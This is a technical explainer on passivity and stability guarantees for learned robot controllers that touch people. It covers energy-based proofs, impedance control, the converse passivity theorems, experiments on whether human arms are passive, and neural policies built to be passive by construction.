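# Passivity and stability guarantees for learned robot controllers near people

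## What do stable, passive and safe mean for a robot controller?

A robot controller is a program that computes, many times a second, how hard each motor should push. Engineers have traditionally derived these programs from equations of motion, but many research groups now train them instead. A neural network turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network until the robot does its task well. Controllers trained this way can fold towels and pick up blocks, but they come with no proof of how the robot will move when it touches something, including a person's arm or face.

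Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, offers one kind of proof that tracks energy and needs no detailed model of the object the robot touches. A robot is *passive* if it never gives out more energy than it held at the start plus what it has received since. When a passive robot touches an object that also generates no energy, the contact cannot set off ever-growing motion. Passivity differs from stability, which means the robot stays near a resting state, and from safety, which means nobody gets hurt, though people often treat the three as one.

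### The energy of a robot arm

Most of the proofs start from one equation. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, write the motion of an arm as

M(q)q̈ + C(q,q̇)q̇ + D(q)q̇ + ∂V/∂q = τ_c + J(q)ᵀF

Here q lists the joint angles, q̇ their velocities and q̈ their accelerations. The inertia matrix M(q) gives the torque that each joint needs per unit of acceleration. It depends on the pose, because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. The term C(q,q̇)q̇ contains the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, which arise when one moving joint carries another around. D(q)q̇ is friction. V(q) is potential energy, mostly from gravity, and its slope ∂V/∂q is the torque needed to hold the arm up.

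On the right-hand side, τ_c denotes the motor torques, and F denotes the force that the robot's surroundings, including people, exert on its hand. The Jacobian matrix J(q) converts joint velocities into hand velocity, ẋ = Jq̇, and its transpose converts a force at the hand into joint torques.

The mechanical energy of the arm is E = ½q̇ᵀM(q)q̇ + V(q). Differentiating it over time gives

dE/dt = q̇ᵀMq̈ + ½q̇ᵀṀq̇ + q̇ᵀ∂V/∂q

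Substituting Mq̈ from the equation of motion cancels the gravity terms and leaves

dE/dt = q̇ᵀτ_c + q̇ᵀJᵀF − q̇ᵀDq̇ + ½q̇ᵀ(Ṁ − 2C)q̇

The last term is zero. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, shows why: if one builds C from the derivatives of the inertia matrix in the standard way, Ṁ − 2C is skew-symmetric (its transpose is its own negative), and a skew-symmetric matrix gives zero when the same vector multiplies it from both sides. Physically, Coriolis forces move kinetic energy from joint to joint without creating any. Other choices of C exist, but only the product Cq̇ affects the motion, so the term vanishes for all of them. Since q̇ᵀJᵀ is just ẋᵀ, what remains is

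dE/dt = q̇ᵀτ_c + ẋᵀF − q̇ᵀDq̇ ≤ q̇ᵀτ_c + ẋᵀF

Energy can enter or leave the arm through two ports, each a pair of variables whose product is power. The motor port pairs motor torque with joint velocity. The *interaction port*, where the robot and its surroundings exchange energy, pairs contact force with contact velocity. Friction only removes energy.

With the motors off, the arm can return no more energy to a person than it already stored plus what the person put in. With the motors on, the controller also sets the motor power q̇ᵀτ_c, which can be as large as the motors allow. The designer has to choose τ_c so that the arm and controller together still satisfy an inequality with only ẋᵀF on the right.

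### Stability and passivity

A resting state is a pose at zero velocity in which all forces balance. It is *stable* if, for any chosen tolerance, motion that starts close enough to it stays within that tolerance forever. It is *asymptotically stable* if the motion also returns to the resting state.

Checking this by solving the equations is rarely possible. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) introduces the alternative with a damped pendulum of mass m and length l, hanging at an angle θ. The pendulum's energy, ½ml²θ̇² − mgl cos θ, changes at the rate −bθ̇², where b is the damping, so it never rises, however the pendulum swings. A *Lyapunov function* generalises this energy. It is a function L of the state that is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else in some region, and never increasing along any motion there. A motion that starts close enough to the resting state therefore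 stays in the region, just as a ball released low in a bowl cannot climb to the rim. If L strictly decreases everywhere away from the resting state, the motion also converges to that state.

The pendulum's energy doesn't quite meet that stricter condition, because the pendulum stops for an instant at each turning point and loses no energy there. But by LaSalle's theorem, a bounded motion still settles among the states where it could remain forever without losing energy. A pendulum at a turning point starts moving again, so near the bottom the only such state is hanging still.

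Passivity concerns a robot whose interaction port is open. In the definition that Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, use, one needs a *storage function* S, which depends on the state, is never negative, and satisfies

S(t) − S(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ ẋᵀF ds

for every possible history of contact forces and every time t. Because S(t) cannot fall below zero, the surroundings can never extract more than S(0) on balance. The storage function need not be physical energy. It may include energy that exists only as a number in the controller.

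Without contact, F = 0 and the inequality reduces to S(t) ≤ S(0). If S also has a strict minimum at the goal pose at rest, then S minus its value there is a Lyapunov function, and the goal is stable. Passivity alone does not guarantee such a minimum. A puck on frictionless ice is passive, with its kinetic energy as storage function, but no position has lower energy than any other, so after one tap it keeps sliding. An unpowered arm is also passive, but its energy is lowest when it hangs limp, which seldom puts the hand where a task needs it.

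### A spring and a damper in software

*Impedance control* moves the minimum. The motors make the robot respond to contact as if a spring and a damper tied it to a chosen set-point q_d. In joint coordinates a simple version is

τ_c = ∂V/∂q − K(q − q_d) − Bq̇

The first term cancels gravity, the stiffness matrix K pulls toward the set-point, and the damping matrix B resists motion. Take as storage function the kinetic energy plus the energy in the software spring, S = ½q̇ᵀMq̇ + ½(q − q_d)ᵀK(q − q_d). As long as q_d and K stay constant, the same calculation as before gives

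dS/dt = ẋᵀF − q̇ᵀ(D + B)q̇

so the controlled arm is passive at the interaction port and stable at the set-point. Designers can also define the spring at the hand instead of the joints, stiff in one direction and soft in another.

For example, suppose a 2 kg mass slides on a line, with a controlled stiffness of 50 N/m, a damping of 4 N·s/m and the set-point at zero. A hand briefly shoves the mass, setting it moving at 1 m/s, and then lets go. The shove puts in ½ · 2 · 1² = 1 joule through the interaction port. Solving mẍ + dẋ + kx = 0 from that point gives the following account.

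| Time (s) | Position (cm) | Speed (m/s) | Kinetic energy (J) | Spring energy (J) | Lost in damper (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 15.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.92 | −8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.92 |

Energy passes between the moving mass and the spring twice per swing while the total shrinks. Someone who caught the mass at its first turning point could recover at most 0.57 J of the 1 J put in, because the rest has dissipated. Control engineers call this surplus dissipation the *passivity margin*, since it can absorb some energy from surroundings that generate it.

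### What a policy is and what it commands

A *policy* is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to a command. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts step by step in a training environment, most often a simulator. After each command, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

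*Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. Its policies received a small camera image plus joint angles and velocities, and issued a command every 40 milliseconds. They trained in 1,024 simulated copies of the task at once. For picking up a block, the reward combined the distance from gripper to block (weight 8), the block's closeness to its target pose (4), a bonus for a successful lift (2) and a term for not hitting the floor (0.25). It had no term for energy or contact force.

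Any energy argument depends a good deal on what the policy commands. Torque is the most direct choice. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023) notes that torque commands give the policy full control over the robot, whereas joint-position and joint-velocity commands pass through a joint impedance controller that turns them into torque. *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019) lists torques, joint velocities, joint positions and hand positions as the most common commands, and also lets the policy set the controller's parameters. In *Learning Robotic Manipulation Skills Using an Adaptive Force-Impedance Action Space* (2021), such a variable-impedance command consists of a set-point, a stiffness and a damping.

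| Command | Torque that results | How the policy can add energy |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | The command itself | By pushing along the direction of motion |
| Velocity q̇_d | K_v(q̇_d − q̇) | By asking for a speed above the present one |
| Set-point q_d | K(q_d − q) − Bq̇ | By moving q_d so that the software spring stretches |
| Set-point, stiffness and damping | The same law, with K and B from the policy | Also by raising K while the spring is stretched |

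The options in the lower rows are often better behaved in practice than torque commands, which Azimi and colleagues found harder to train and unstable in simulation. But the spring and damper are passive only while the set-point and stiffness stay constant. If the set-point jumps by 20 cm while the 2 kg mass is at rest, the software spring stores 1 J, as much as the shove delivered, even though nobody has touched the robot.

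Changing stiffness is worse. At the first turning point, the mass is 15 cm out and the spring holds 0.57 J. If the policy raises the stiffness from 50 to 200 N/m there, the spring holds 2.29 J, and the mass comes back through the set-point at 1.28 m/s, faster than the hand ever pushed it. At the set-point the spring is slack, so lowering the stiffness back to 50 N/m removes no energy. If the policy does that and repeats the cycle, the speed grows by 28% with every half-swing and passes 4 m/s in under three seconds. The robot would be stable and passive if the stiffness stayed fixed at either value. Variable stiffness is still useful (in the 2019 experiments it earned more reward on wiping a surface, where the right contact force matters), so forbidding it outright would sacrifice some performance.

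### Why training and success rates prove nothing about unvisited states

Reinforcement learning improves the average reward over the states a policy visits, but a Lyapunov or passivity proof needs an inequality to hold at every state in a region and for every contact force. Improving the average does not ensure that the inequality holds. Checking it at many sampled states leaves the states between them unchecked, though Tedrake notes that the result may extend beyond the samples if one adds assumptions about how smooth the functions are.

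Task success is even weaker evidence, because it shows only whether the robot finished the job. In the block-picking study, all four command types that Azimi and colleagues compared reached 98 to 100% success in the training environment. On the real arm, with twelve trials each, the policies using joint velocities and joint-position increments succeeded every time. The policy using hand-pose increments succeeded in 42% of trials, and the one using hand-pose velocities never succeeded, often drifting into unstable configurations or leaving the workspace. Even twelve successes in twelve trials are weak evidence, because a policy that fails one time in five has about a 7% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

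More trials reduce the uncertainty, but only for the conditions tested. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials. It adds that claims about unseen objects depend on how many objects the experimenters test, regardless of how many times they test each one. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that such statistical bounds do not establish robustness when conditions change.

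A learned policy's success rate can fall sharply when the task or conditions change. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy tuned by reinforcement learning succeeded in 98.7% of attempts at putting a book into a caddy, but in only 2.0% after the experimenters replaced the target with a different kind of object. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that a policy trained to imitate human corrections closed a bin in 93% of trials under the original conditions and in 7% under disturbances. The paper's own reinforcement-learning method was more robust on some tasks, but its success rate on hanging a decorative knot still fell by 47%.

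Not all learned policies are this fragile. The policies in *RL-100* (2025), trained by reinforcement learning on real robots, averaged 96% success across the tested scenarios, some of which had people dragging, pushing and tapping the objects or the robot mid-task. This is good evidence that learned policies can recover from trouble, but it covers only the disturbances that the experimenters thought of.

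*RoboPRO* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for not counting a policy's contacts with obstacles, which means a policy can score well on success rate and still be unsafe to deploy. Azimi and colleagues saw something similar when their robot pushed a block across a table. The joint-velocity policy moved the block farthest, but it also collided repeatedly, mainly by striking the block's edges with force. The policies that used position commands made gentler contact. The researchers credit the tuned impedance controller underneath for this, as the policies had not learned to avoid contact.

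### Bounded motion, no net energy, nobody hurt

Stable means that the robot's motion stays bounded, passive means that the robot generates no net energy through its interaction port, and safe means that nobody is hurt. None of these properties implies the next without further assumptions.

Walking robots show that motion can be bounded without passivity. Califano and colleagues point out that periodic locomotion needs a continuous supply of energy, which a purely passive design cannot provide, yet a good gait repeats without growing. The puck on the ice is the opposite case, since it is passive but its position is unbounded. A robot whose motion is bounded on its own may lose that property on contact. According to *A hybrid model-based evolutionary optimization with passive boundaries for physical human-robot interaction* (2022), two systems that are each stable but not passive may become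 unstable when joined, while two passive ones stay stable.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, call the belief that passivity equals safety a frequent misconception. A passive system can start with a lot of stored energy and release all of it quickly. For example, when the 2 kg mass is held one metre from its set-point, the software spring stores 25 J. If the mass is then released, it crosses the set-point at about 3.5 m/s. The passivity inequality holds throughout, because S(0) was 25 J, but it would not protect a person whose face was in the way. The same is true of an *energy tank*, a software account of the energy that a controller may still inject, if its initial level is too high.

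The 2026 review also describes a person who runs into a robot that is standing still. The person may be injured even though the robot is stable and passive. Safety in this sense depends on the person, the task and the place as well as the machine, which is why safety standards set limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body.

### Two senses of "certify"

In mathematics, certifying a property means proving it. Tedrake uses the word this way when he says that a Lyapunov function certifies that a resting state is stable. The proof covers every state in the stated region of the model, including states that were never tested, but it does not guarantee anything about machines that the model describes badly.

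In a safety assessment, certifying means approving a particular installation after someone has examined it against a standard. Zanella and colleagues explain in their review that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for integrating industrial robots into workplaces, changed what can be validated as collaborative, meaning fit for work alongside people. One can now validate only an application, and no longer the robot by itself. Two identical arms could run the same policy under the same passivity proof, but if one hands over foam blocks and the other hands over knives, each would still need its own assessment.

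## Why should a robot that touches people be passive, and are people passive?

Designers can't list in advance everything a robot will touch. A robot arm in a kitchen may touch a table, a curtain, a dog or somebody's elbow, and its designers don't have accurate equations of motion for any of them. If the robot is passive, they don't need those equations to guarantee stability, provided that whatever it touches is passive too.

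### Two passive bodies in contact

Suppose a robot with storage function S_r touches an object with storage function S_o. During contact the two share the velocity ẋ. The object pushes on the robot with force F, and the robot pushes back with −F, so the power ẋᵀF that enters the robot is exactly the power that leaves the object. Adding the two passivity inequalities cancels it:

S_r(t) + S_o(t) ≤ S_r(0) + S_o(0)

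This is the passivity theorem in its simplest form. The total energy of the robot and the object cannot rise, so if both storage functions grow with speed and displacement, the motion stays bounded. The object can be hard or soft, nonlinear, and made of any number of moving parts, as long as it is passive.

Hogan's MIT lecture notes, *Interaction Stability*, show that if a robot under impedance control and an object would each settle on their own, the pair also settles after they touch. This holds even when the controller's formula for the contact point is wrong, such as when someone leans on the robot's forearm instead of its hand. The total energy still falls as long as the controller's Jacobian is the derivative of that same wrong formula. This is useful because people seldom touch a robot only at the gripper.

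People also push robots deliberately, and a good guarantee should cover that. It takes a slightly stronger property. A robot is *output strictly passive* if, starting from rest with nothing stored, it always absorbs at least ε∫|ẋ|²dt for some fixed ε > 0. A mass with a 4 N·s/m damper has ε = 4. Now let an outside force e act on the robot while it touches some passive object. The energy that e supplies equals what the robot absorbs plus what the object absorbs, and the second amount is never negative. Therefore

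ε‖ẋ‖² ≤ ∫eᵀẋ dt ≤ ‖e‖ ‖ẋ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the integral of the square, and the second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by ‖ẋ‖ gives ‖ẋ‖ ≤ ‖e‖/ε. Control engineers call this a finite gain. A push of limited total size produces motion of limited total size, whatever passive object the robot is touching at the time.

### The converse theorem

If a linear robot with one input and one output is not passive, one can construct a passive object that makes the pair unstable, so no weaker property guarantees stability with every passive object. Colgate and Hogan (1988) showed this in *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems* using the Nyquist test, which determines stability from a system's response to vibration at each frequency.

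Khong and van der Schaft (2017) stated a version for nonlinear robots in *Converse passivity theorems*. The robot must be bounded, meaning that a finite push produces finite motion when it touches nothing, and time-invariant, meaning that the same push produces the same motion whenever it is applied. They wrote that such a robot has finite gain in contact with every passive object if and only if it is output strictly passive.

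The journal version, *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2018), is narrower. The object may be nonlinear, but the robot must be the sum of a linear time-invariant part and a linear passive part that may vary with time. The paper proves that a bounded robot of this kind is output strictly passive if and only if there is a single number γ such that ‖ẋ‖ ≤ γ‖e‖ for every outside force e and every bounded passive object.

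The "if" half is the calculation above. For "only if", let u be the total force on the robot, which is e plus the object's push. The object then absorbs ⟨ẋ, e − u⟩, where the brackets denote the integral of the product. If the robot has gain γ with every passive object, then for every motion that the robot can make,

⟨ẋ, e − u⟩ ≥ 0 implies ‖ẋ‖² − γ²‖e‖² ≤ 0

An older result, the S-procedure lossless theorem of Megretski and Treil, turns this implication into one inequality. There must be a constant μ ≥ 0 such that

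‖ẋ‖² − γ²‖e‖² + μ⟨ẋ, e − u⟩ ≤ 0

for all these motions. Setting e = 0 leaves μ⟨ẋ, u⟩ ≥ ‖ẋ‖², which is output strict passivity with ε = 1/μ.

The lossless theorem applies only if the possible signals form a vector space, so that adding two possible motions, with their forces, gives another possible motion. Linear robots meet this condition but nonlinear ones generally don't, which explains the narrower statement. Real arms are nonlinear because their inertia depends on pose, and a neural policy adds more nonlinearity. The "if and only if" result therefore doesn't cover real arms running learned policies.

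Stefano Stramigioli published a weaker result for nonlinear robots in 2015. As Khong and van der Schaft summarise it, for any robot that is not passive and any amount of energy K, there is a passive object that extracts more than K from the robot. That is a good reason to worry, but each K may need a different object, so the result doesn't show that any single object would drive the motion to infinity.

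For linear time-invariant robots, Khong and Kao (2019), in *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints*, explicitly construct destabilising objects that are also linear and time-invariant, so such objects need not be exotic. Their theorem also shows that if every object the robot meets dissipates at least a little energy at all frequencies, passivity of the robot is both necessary and sufficient for stability, so the robot need not be strictly passive.

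### A stable robot and a 1.5 kg weight

The simplest destabilising object is a lump of metal. Hogan takes a robot with *integral action*, which means that the controller adds up the position error over time and pushes in proportion to the sum. Engineers like integral action because it removes small persistent errors. For a mass m with damping b, stiffness k, integral gain g and set-point zero, the motion obeys

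mẍ + bẋ + kx + g∫x dt = F

On its own, this robot is stable exactly when bk > gm. With m = 1 kg, b = 4 N·s/m, k = 10 N/m and g = 20 N/(m·s), the condition is 40 > 20, so the robot settles. If a free 1.5 kg weight is attached, or the gripper closes on a full bottle of the same mass, the moving mass rises to 2.5 kg. The added weight is passive because it can only store kinetic energy and give it back, but stability would now require 40 > 50, so the oscillation grows.

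The reason shows up in the robot's impedance, the ratio of force to velocity when the robot moves back and forth at angular frequency ω:

Z(jω) = jωm + b + k/(jω) + g/(jω)²

Its real part is b − g/ω² = 4 − 20/ω². This acts as the robot's damping at that frequency, and multiplying it by half the squared peak speed gives the average power the robot absorbs. The mass and the spring contribute nothing to it because they return all the energy they take up. The integral term acts as a negative damper because the running sum of the error peaks a quarter of a cycle after the error, which makes the corrective force point along the velocity. In fast motion the sum has little time to build up, so the damping b outweighs it. Below √5 ≈ 2.24 rad/s, where a cycle takes more than 2.8 seconds, the real part is negative and the robot gives out energy, so it is not passive.

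Alone, the robot oscillates just above that limit. Every bit of added mass slows the oscillation.

| Attached mass (kg) | Length of a cycle (s) | Robot's damping at that frequency (N·s/m) | Size of each swing relative to the one a cycle earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.45 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.61 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.81 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | −0.56 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 3.50 | −2.21 | 2.48 |

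With a 1.5 kg mass attached, a 1 cm swing grows to 27 cm in half a minute. Lowering the gain g only raises the mass at which the pair becomes unstable. Hogan points out that for any positive gain, the pair is unstable when the attached mass exceeds bk/g − m, which is 19 kg at g = 2.

A learned policy can have integral action that nobody designed into it. Some of the policies that Azimi and colleagues tested command small increments of joint position. If the controller adds each increment to the previous set-point, and the policy always commands a correction proportional to the error, the set-point accumulates the error, which is integral action. Trials in free space would not reveal the problem, because this robot settles well when it holds nothing.

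### Do people's arms absorb energy?

Muscles do mechanical work, so in the plainest sense a person is not passive. But the theorem's premise fails only if the arm generates energy *in response to* the robot's motion, because that energy can go round the loop and build up. A deliberate shove is an outside force like e above, and the finite gain covers it. *A Grasp-based Passivity Signature for Haptics-enabled Human-Robot Interaction* (Atashzar, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2017) splits the force of the hand along these lines, into an active part that only needs to be bounded and a reactive part that resists motion.

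*Is the Human Operator in a Teleoperation System Passive?* (Dyck, Jazayeri and Tavakoli, 2013) is the best-known test of whether people are passive, and its only subject was a 23-year-old man. In teleoperation, a person moves one robot by hand and a second robot elsewhere copies the motion. The man sat at a small planar robot with his elbow in a sling and a belt around his torso. In five trials he relaxed while the robot jerked his hand by 5 mm in random directions. In ten more he gripped the handle rigidly and tried to keep his hand on a target while the robot pushed it, with 2 N in five trials and 5 N in the other five. For each trial the researchers fitted matrices of inertia, damping and stiffness to the recorded forces and motions, then checked whether an arm with those values would absorb energy at every frequency up to 10 Hz.

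All five relaxed trials were passive. Seven of the ten rigid-grasp trials (all five at 2 N and two at 5 N) were active, meaning not passive. Dyck and colleagues attribute the worse result for the gentler push to reaction time. For about 150 milliseconds the man could not respond, and his arm absorbed energy as the push displaced it. Then he did work to bring the hand back. A strong push moves the hand fast, so the arm usually absorbs more energy at first than it takes to bring the hand back. After a weak push, the arm usually absorbs less energy than the return takes.

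The count of seven active trials, however, depends on how the fitted matrices are processed. A real limb has a symmetric inertia matrix and a set of real springs has a symmetric stiffness matrix, but matrices fitted to noisy data are never quite symmetric. Dyck and colleagues discarded the asymmetric part of the stiffness but kept that of the inertia. In all seven active trials, the fitted damping alone would absorb energy in every direction, and the published matrices fail the passivity test only because the fitted inertia is asymmetric. Making the inertia symmetric as well would make all fifteen trials passive.

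In a stricter analysis, the researchers left in any stiffness asymmetry above 5%, because real springs on the same robot had always shown less. Thirteen of the fifteen trials then came out active, which must include at least three of the relaxed ones. The same recordings can therefore yield anywhere from zero to thirteen active trials, depending on the analysis. Some of the asymmetry may be real, because a person correcting an error does not behave like a mass on a spring. But in one trial the fitted inertia was negative in one direction, so the model clearly fit that trial poorly.

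In a companion experiment, the same group avoided the fitting by adding up force times velocity over time for a 29-year-old man (Jazayeri, Dyck and Tavakoli, *Stability Analysis of Teleoperation Systems under Strictly Passive and Non-passive Operator*). In five trials with the man relaxed, the total never fell below zero, and his arm absorbed at least as much as a damper of 10.81 ± 0.78 N·s/m would have. In four other trials, the robot's position controller was off and the man followed a dot that kept jumping 5 mm away and back on a screen. The total went negative in these trials, with a shortage equivalent to a damper of −27.19 ± 3.46 N·s/m.

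That second figure probably overstates the instability. The man moved because the dot moved, so much of his energy came from deliberate movement, which a finite gain already covers. Counting all of it as a reaction to the robot gives something like a worst case.

Atashzar and colleagues measured the reactive part by itself, and on more people. In 80 experiments, they tested the arms of 11 healthy adults and the wrists of 11, with some people in both groups. A robot moved the limb back and forth at up to 2 Hz in eight directions while the participants held the handle either loosely (under 5% of their maximum grip) or hard (about 80%). Gripping hard raised energy absorption by 82% on average in the arm and by 370% in the wrist. Absorption also varied with direction, and one participant's relaxed arm absorbed three times as much in the best direction as in the worst. In a follow-up on eight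 people's wrists, most of the gain came with the first 20% of grip strength.

The instructions explain why this result differs from that of Dyck and colleagues, whose subject became active when he stiffened. Atashzar's participants squeezed the handle but had no target to hold, so they had nothing to correct. Dyck's subject was trying to return his hand to a fixed point. Tense muscles absorb energy, but correcting the hand's position can generate it. People near a robot do both, for example when someone steadies a part that the robot is pulling at.

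In the newest of these measurements, *Harnessing the Power of Human Biomechanics in Force-Position Domain* (2023), Zhou, Paik and Atashzar moved the arms of five healthy people at 0.5 to 2 Hz and found that passivity declined above 1 Hz. They paired force with position instead of velocity because some controllers exchange those two signals, but the product of force and position is not power. As they point out, an ordinary damped mass on a spring also fails this test above the frequency √(K/M). Dyck's relaxed subject averaged 1.5 kg and 71 N/m in the sideways direction, which puts that limit at 1.1 Hz. A perfectly passive arm would therefore have shown roughly the same decline, so the result is not evidence that arms generate energy, though it matters for designing controllers that exchange force and position.

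The evidence that people are passive is thin, given how many proofs depend on it. The evidence against it comes from two young men and fourteen trials, and most of it can be disputed. The evidence for it is better, but it comes from a few small groups of healthy adults aged 40 or under, who sat at a robot, held a handle and knew that the robot would move them. None of these experiments included children, older people, or anyone whom a robot touched unexpectedly on the back or the face. Atashzar and colleagues note that patients may have reflexes that generate energy after a stroke, and that nobody has yet done the clinical study needed to find out.

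### Covering the person's energy with the robot's margin

Fortunately the theorem does not collapse if people are somewhat active. Suppose the person's reaction can generate energy, but never more than λ∫|ẋ|²dt, and the robot absorbs at least ε∫|ẋ|²dt. Adding the two gives

∫eᵀẋ dt ≥ (ε − λ)‖ẋ‖²

so the pair still has a finite gain, 1/(ε − λ), as long as

ε > λ

The robot's passivity margin has to exceed the person's shortage. Jazayeri's average shortage is 27.19 N·s/m, so a damper that provides 4 N·s/m is far from enough. One standard deviation above the average is 30.65 N·s/m, so a cautious designer might choose 31 N·s/m. With that much damping, someone guiding the robot by hand at 0.5 m/s would have to push with 15.5 N instead of 2 N, and the robot's motors would have to overcome the same drag whenever the policy commanded motion.

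Jazayeri and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for teleoperation. It depends on the person's impedance only through the lower limit of its real part. The stiffness and mass of the person's arm don't matter, nor does the most energy it can absorb, so an experimenter needs to measure only that lower limit to find λ.

The inequality also allows the robot to generate some energy if the person absorbs energy. Rehabilitation robots need this because they help a weak arm move by feeding energy into it. Atashzar and colleagues built a controller that measures grip pressure and uses a map recorded beforehand for that person to look up how much the hand can absorb in the current direction. It reduces the force only when the planned power exceeds this amount. The maps differed so much from person to person that the researchers called them signatures, so the method suits a patient who comes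 back every week. A robot among strangers has no such maps, so it is safer not to rely on people absorbing any extra energy.

### Does a robot have to be passive?

Many robotics researchers conclude from the converse theorem that a controlled robot should always be passive at its interaction port, a position Califano and colleagues call "passivity as must". These researchers reason that any model of the surroundings will be wrong at some point during a task, and that only a passive robot is stable with every passive object it could meet. Califano and colleagues go on to question this position, even though one of the paper's four authors is Stramigioli, whose 2015 result underlies it.

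Califano and colleagues write that the argument for passivity is valid but has nothing to do with how well the robot performs its task. Passivity protects against the worst passive object anyone could construct, which the robot may never encounter. They therefore doubt that designs should be based on the distinction between passive and active surroundings, and suggest asking which surroundings go with which tasks.

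The integral-action robot supports them up to a point. Suppose it meets the relaxed arm of Dyck's subject instead of a free 1.5 kg weight. The arm has the same 1.5 kg of sideways inertia, but it adds about 5.8 N·s/m of damping and 71 N/m of stiffness. If we ignore the coupling between directions, bk is now roughly 800 and gm roughly 50, so the pair meets the stability condition bk > gm by a wide margin, even though the robot is not passive and the arm is as heavy as the weight. Khong and van der Schaft have a similar example, a mass whose controller pushes it slightly in the direction it is moving. If the mass is 1 kg and its damping is −0.5 N·s/m, its oscillation grows on a frictionless 1 N/m spring, but real springs always have some drag, and a moderate amount makes the mass settle.

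However, the 1.5 kg object that makes the integral-action robot unstable is realistic, because robots routinely pick up objects of that mass. A designer who considered only the hand guiding the robot would have overlooked a bottle in its gripper.

Khong and Kao's theorem clarifies what the two camps disagree about. For any class of linear surroundings described by a quadratic inequality of a certain form, it gives a matching inequality that is necessary and sufficient for the robot to tolerate the whole class. Tolerating all passive objects requires passivity. A designer who can defend a smaller class can use a weaker condition, while one who wants to include active people needs a stronger one. In a factory cell where a robot handles the same part all day, the class is small and measurable. For a robot that works among strangers, nobody knows the class well, and the measurements above give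 some reason to think that it extends beyond passive surroundings. Passivity with a generous margin is a sensible default there, but the theorems don't prove that every robot that touches people must be passive.

### Passive in the long run

Keeping a controller passive limits its performance at all times, even when nothing is about to go wrong. Several designs therefore monitor the energy and intervene only when necessary. The classic version keeps a running total of force times velocity and adds damping as soon as the total is about to turn negative.

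*Ultimate Passivity* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the energy total E go negative for a while. It calls a system ultimately passive if E never falls below some fixed −α_t and is at least α_s ≥ 0 in the long run. The controller has a nominal mode, which does what the designer wants and needs no guarantee of its own, and a conservative mode, which adds heavy damping. It switches to the conservative mode when the predicted total drops below a lower limit, and switches back when the total has climbed past an upper limit. In the main experiment the limits were −0.1 J and +0.1 J. A 2 kg mass moving at about 0.3 m/s has 0.1 J of kinetic energy.

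The proof does not require a passive person. It assumes that the energy exchanged by the person and the energy exchanged by the robot each change by at most a fixed amount per time step, which is true of any real person or machine. The proof depends most on a third assumption, that whenever the total energy is moderately negative, the conservative mode can bring it back to zero within a finite number of steps, whatever the person does. The formal long-run guarantee also depends on a cap on the number of switches, after which the conservative mode stays on permanently. Guo and colleagues say that the cap isn't always needed in practice, because real sessions end.

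They tested the controller on a planar robot that measures the force of the hand and moves like a virtual object with a mass of 0.24 kg and almost no damping. A person moved the handle suddenly, stopped abruptly and kept their arm as stiff as possible. Without any protection, the robot kept oscillating and its energy total kept falling. The classic controller also failed, because a delay of about 6 milliseconds in the robot's velocity control put the added damping out of step with the force. A version of the energy tank stabilised the robot, as did the ultimately passive controller, whose conservative mode added 0.1 kg of virtual mass and 50 N·s/m of damping.

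The theorem does not rule out using a learned policy as the nominal mode, although Guo and colleagues did not try one. Two passive systems combine into a passive system, but the same is not always true of ultimately passive systems, so Guo and colleagues advise analysing each combination separately.

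## Can a neural policy be built so that it is passive whatever it learns?

A neural policy can be built to be passive whatever it learns, but only for a limited class of tasks. A designer can restrict the network's form so that every setting of its weights gives a passive robot, and can prove this once, before training starts. The clearest example is in *Learning Deep Energy Shaping Policies for Stability-Guaranteed Manipulation* (Khader, Yin and colleagues, 2021), where such a policy learned to push a peg into a hole using a real robot arm.

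### A policy that follows an energy landscape

Their policy uses *energy shaping*, which replaces the robot's natural potential energy with a chosen one whose minimum is the goal, and adds damping. Impedance control is the simplest case, because there the chosen potential energy is that of a single spring. Khader and colleagues let a network learn the potential instead. The policy commands the force

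u = −Sx − ∂Ψ/∂x − D(ẋ)ẋ

where x is the position measured from the goal. S is now a stiffness matrix, which describes a weak ordinary spring. Ψ is a learned potential energy, and its slope gives most of the force. D is a learned damping matrix that depends on velocity. A separate controller cancels gravity.

The hand moves as if rolling downhill on the potential, slowed by damping. A curved valley in the potential can guide the hand sideways until it is above a hole and then down into it, which a single spring cannot do.

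The stiffness can also vary from place to place without adding energy to the motion, unlike in the earlier example, where the policy raised it at each turning point. The landscape's force is the slope of one fixed function of position, so the hand gets back exactly as much energy on the way down as it lost on the way up.

### Building the constraints into the network

The proof requires S and D to be positive definite and Ψ to be convex with its minimum at the goal. (A matrix A is positive definite if vᵀAv > 0 for every nonzero v.) The condition on S is easy to meet because S is diagonal and the program clamps its diagonal entries between 0.001 and 5.

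Ψ is an *input-convex neural network*. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so it has no hills and no separate second valley. Each layer of the network computes

z_{i+1} = g(W_i z_i + U_i x)

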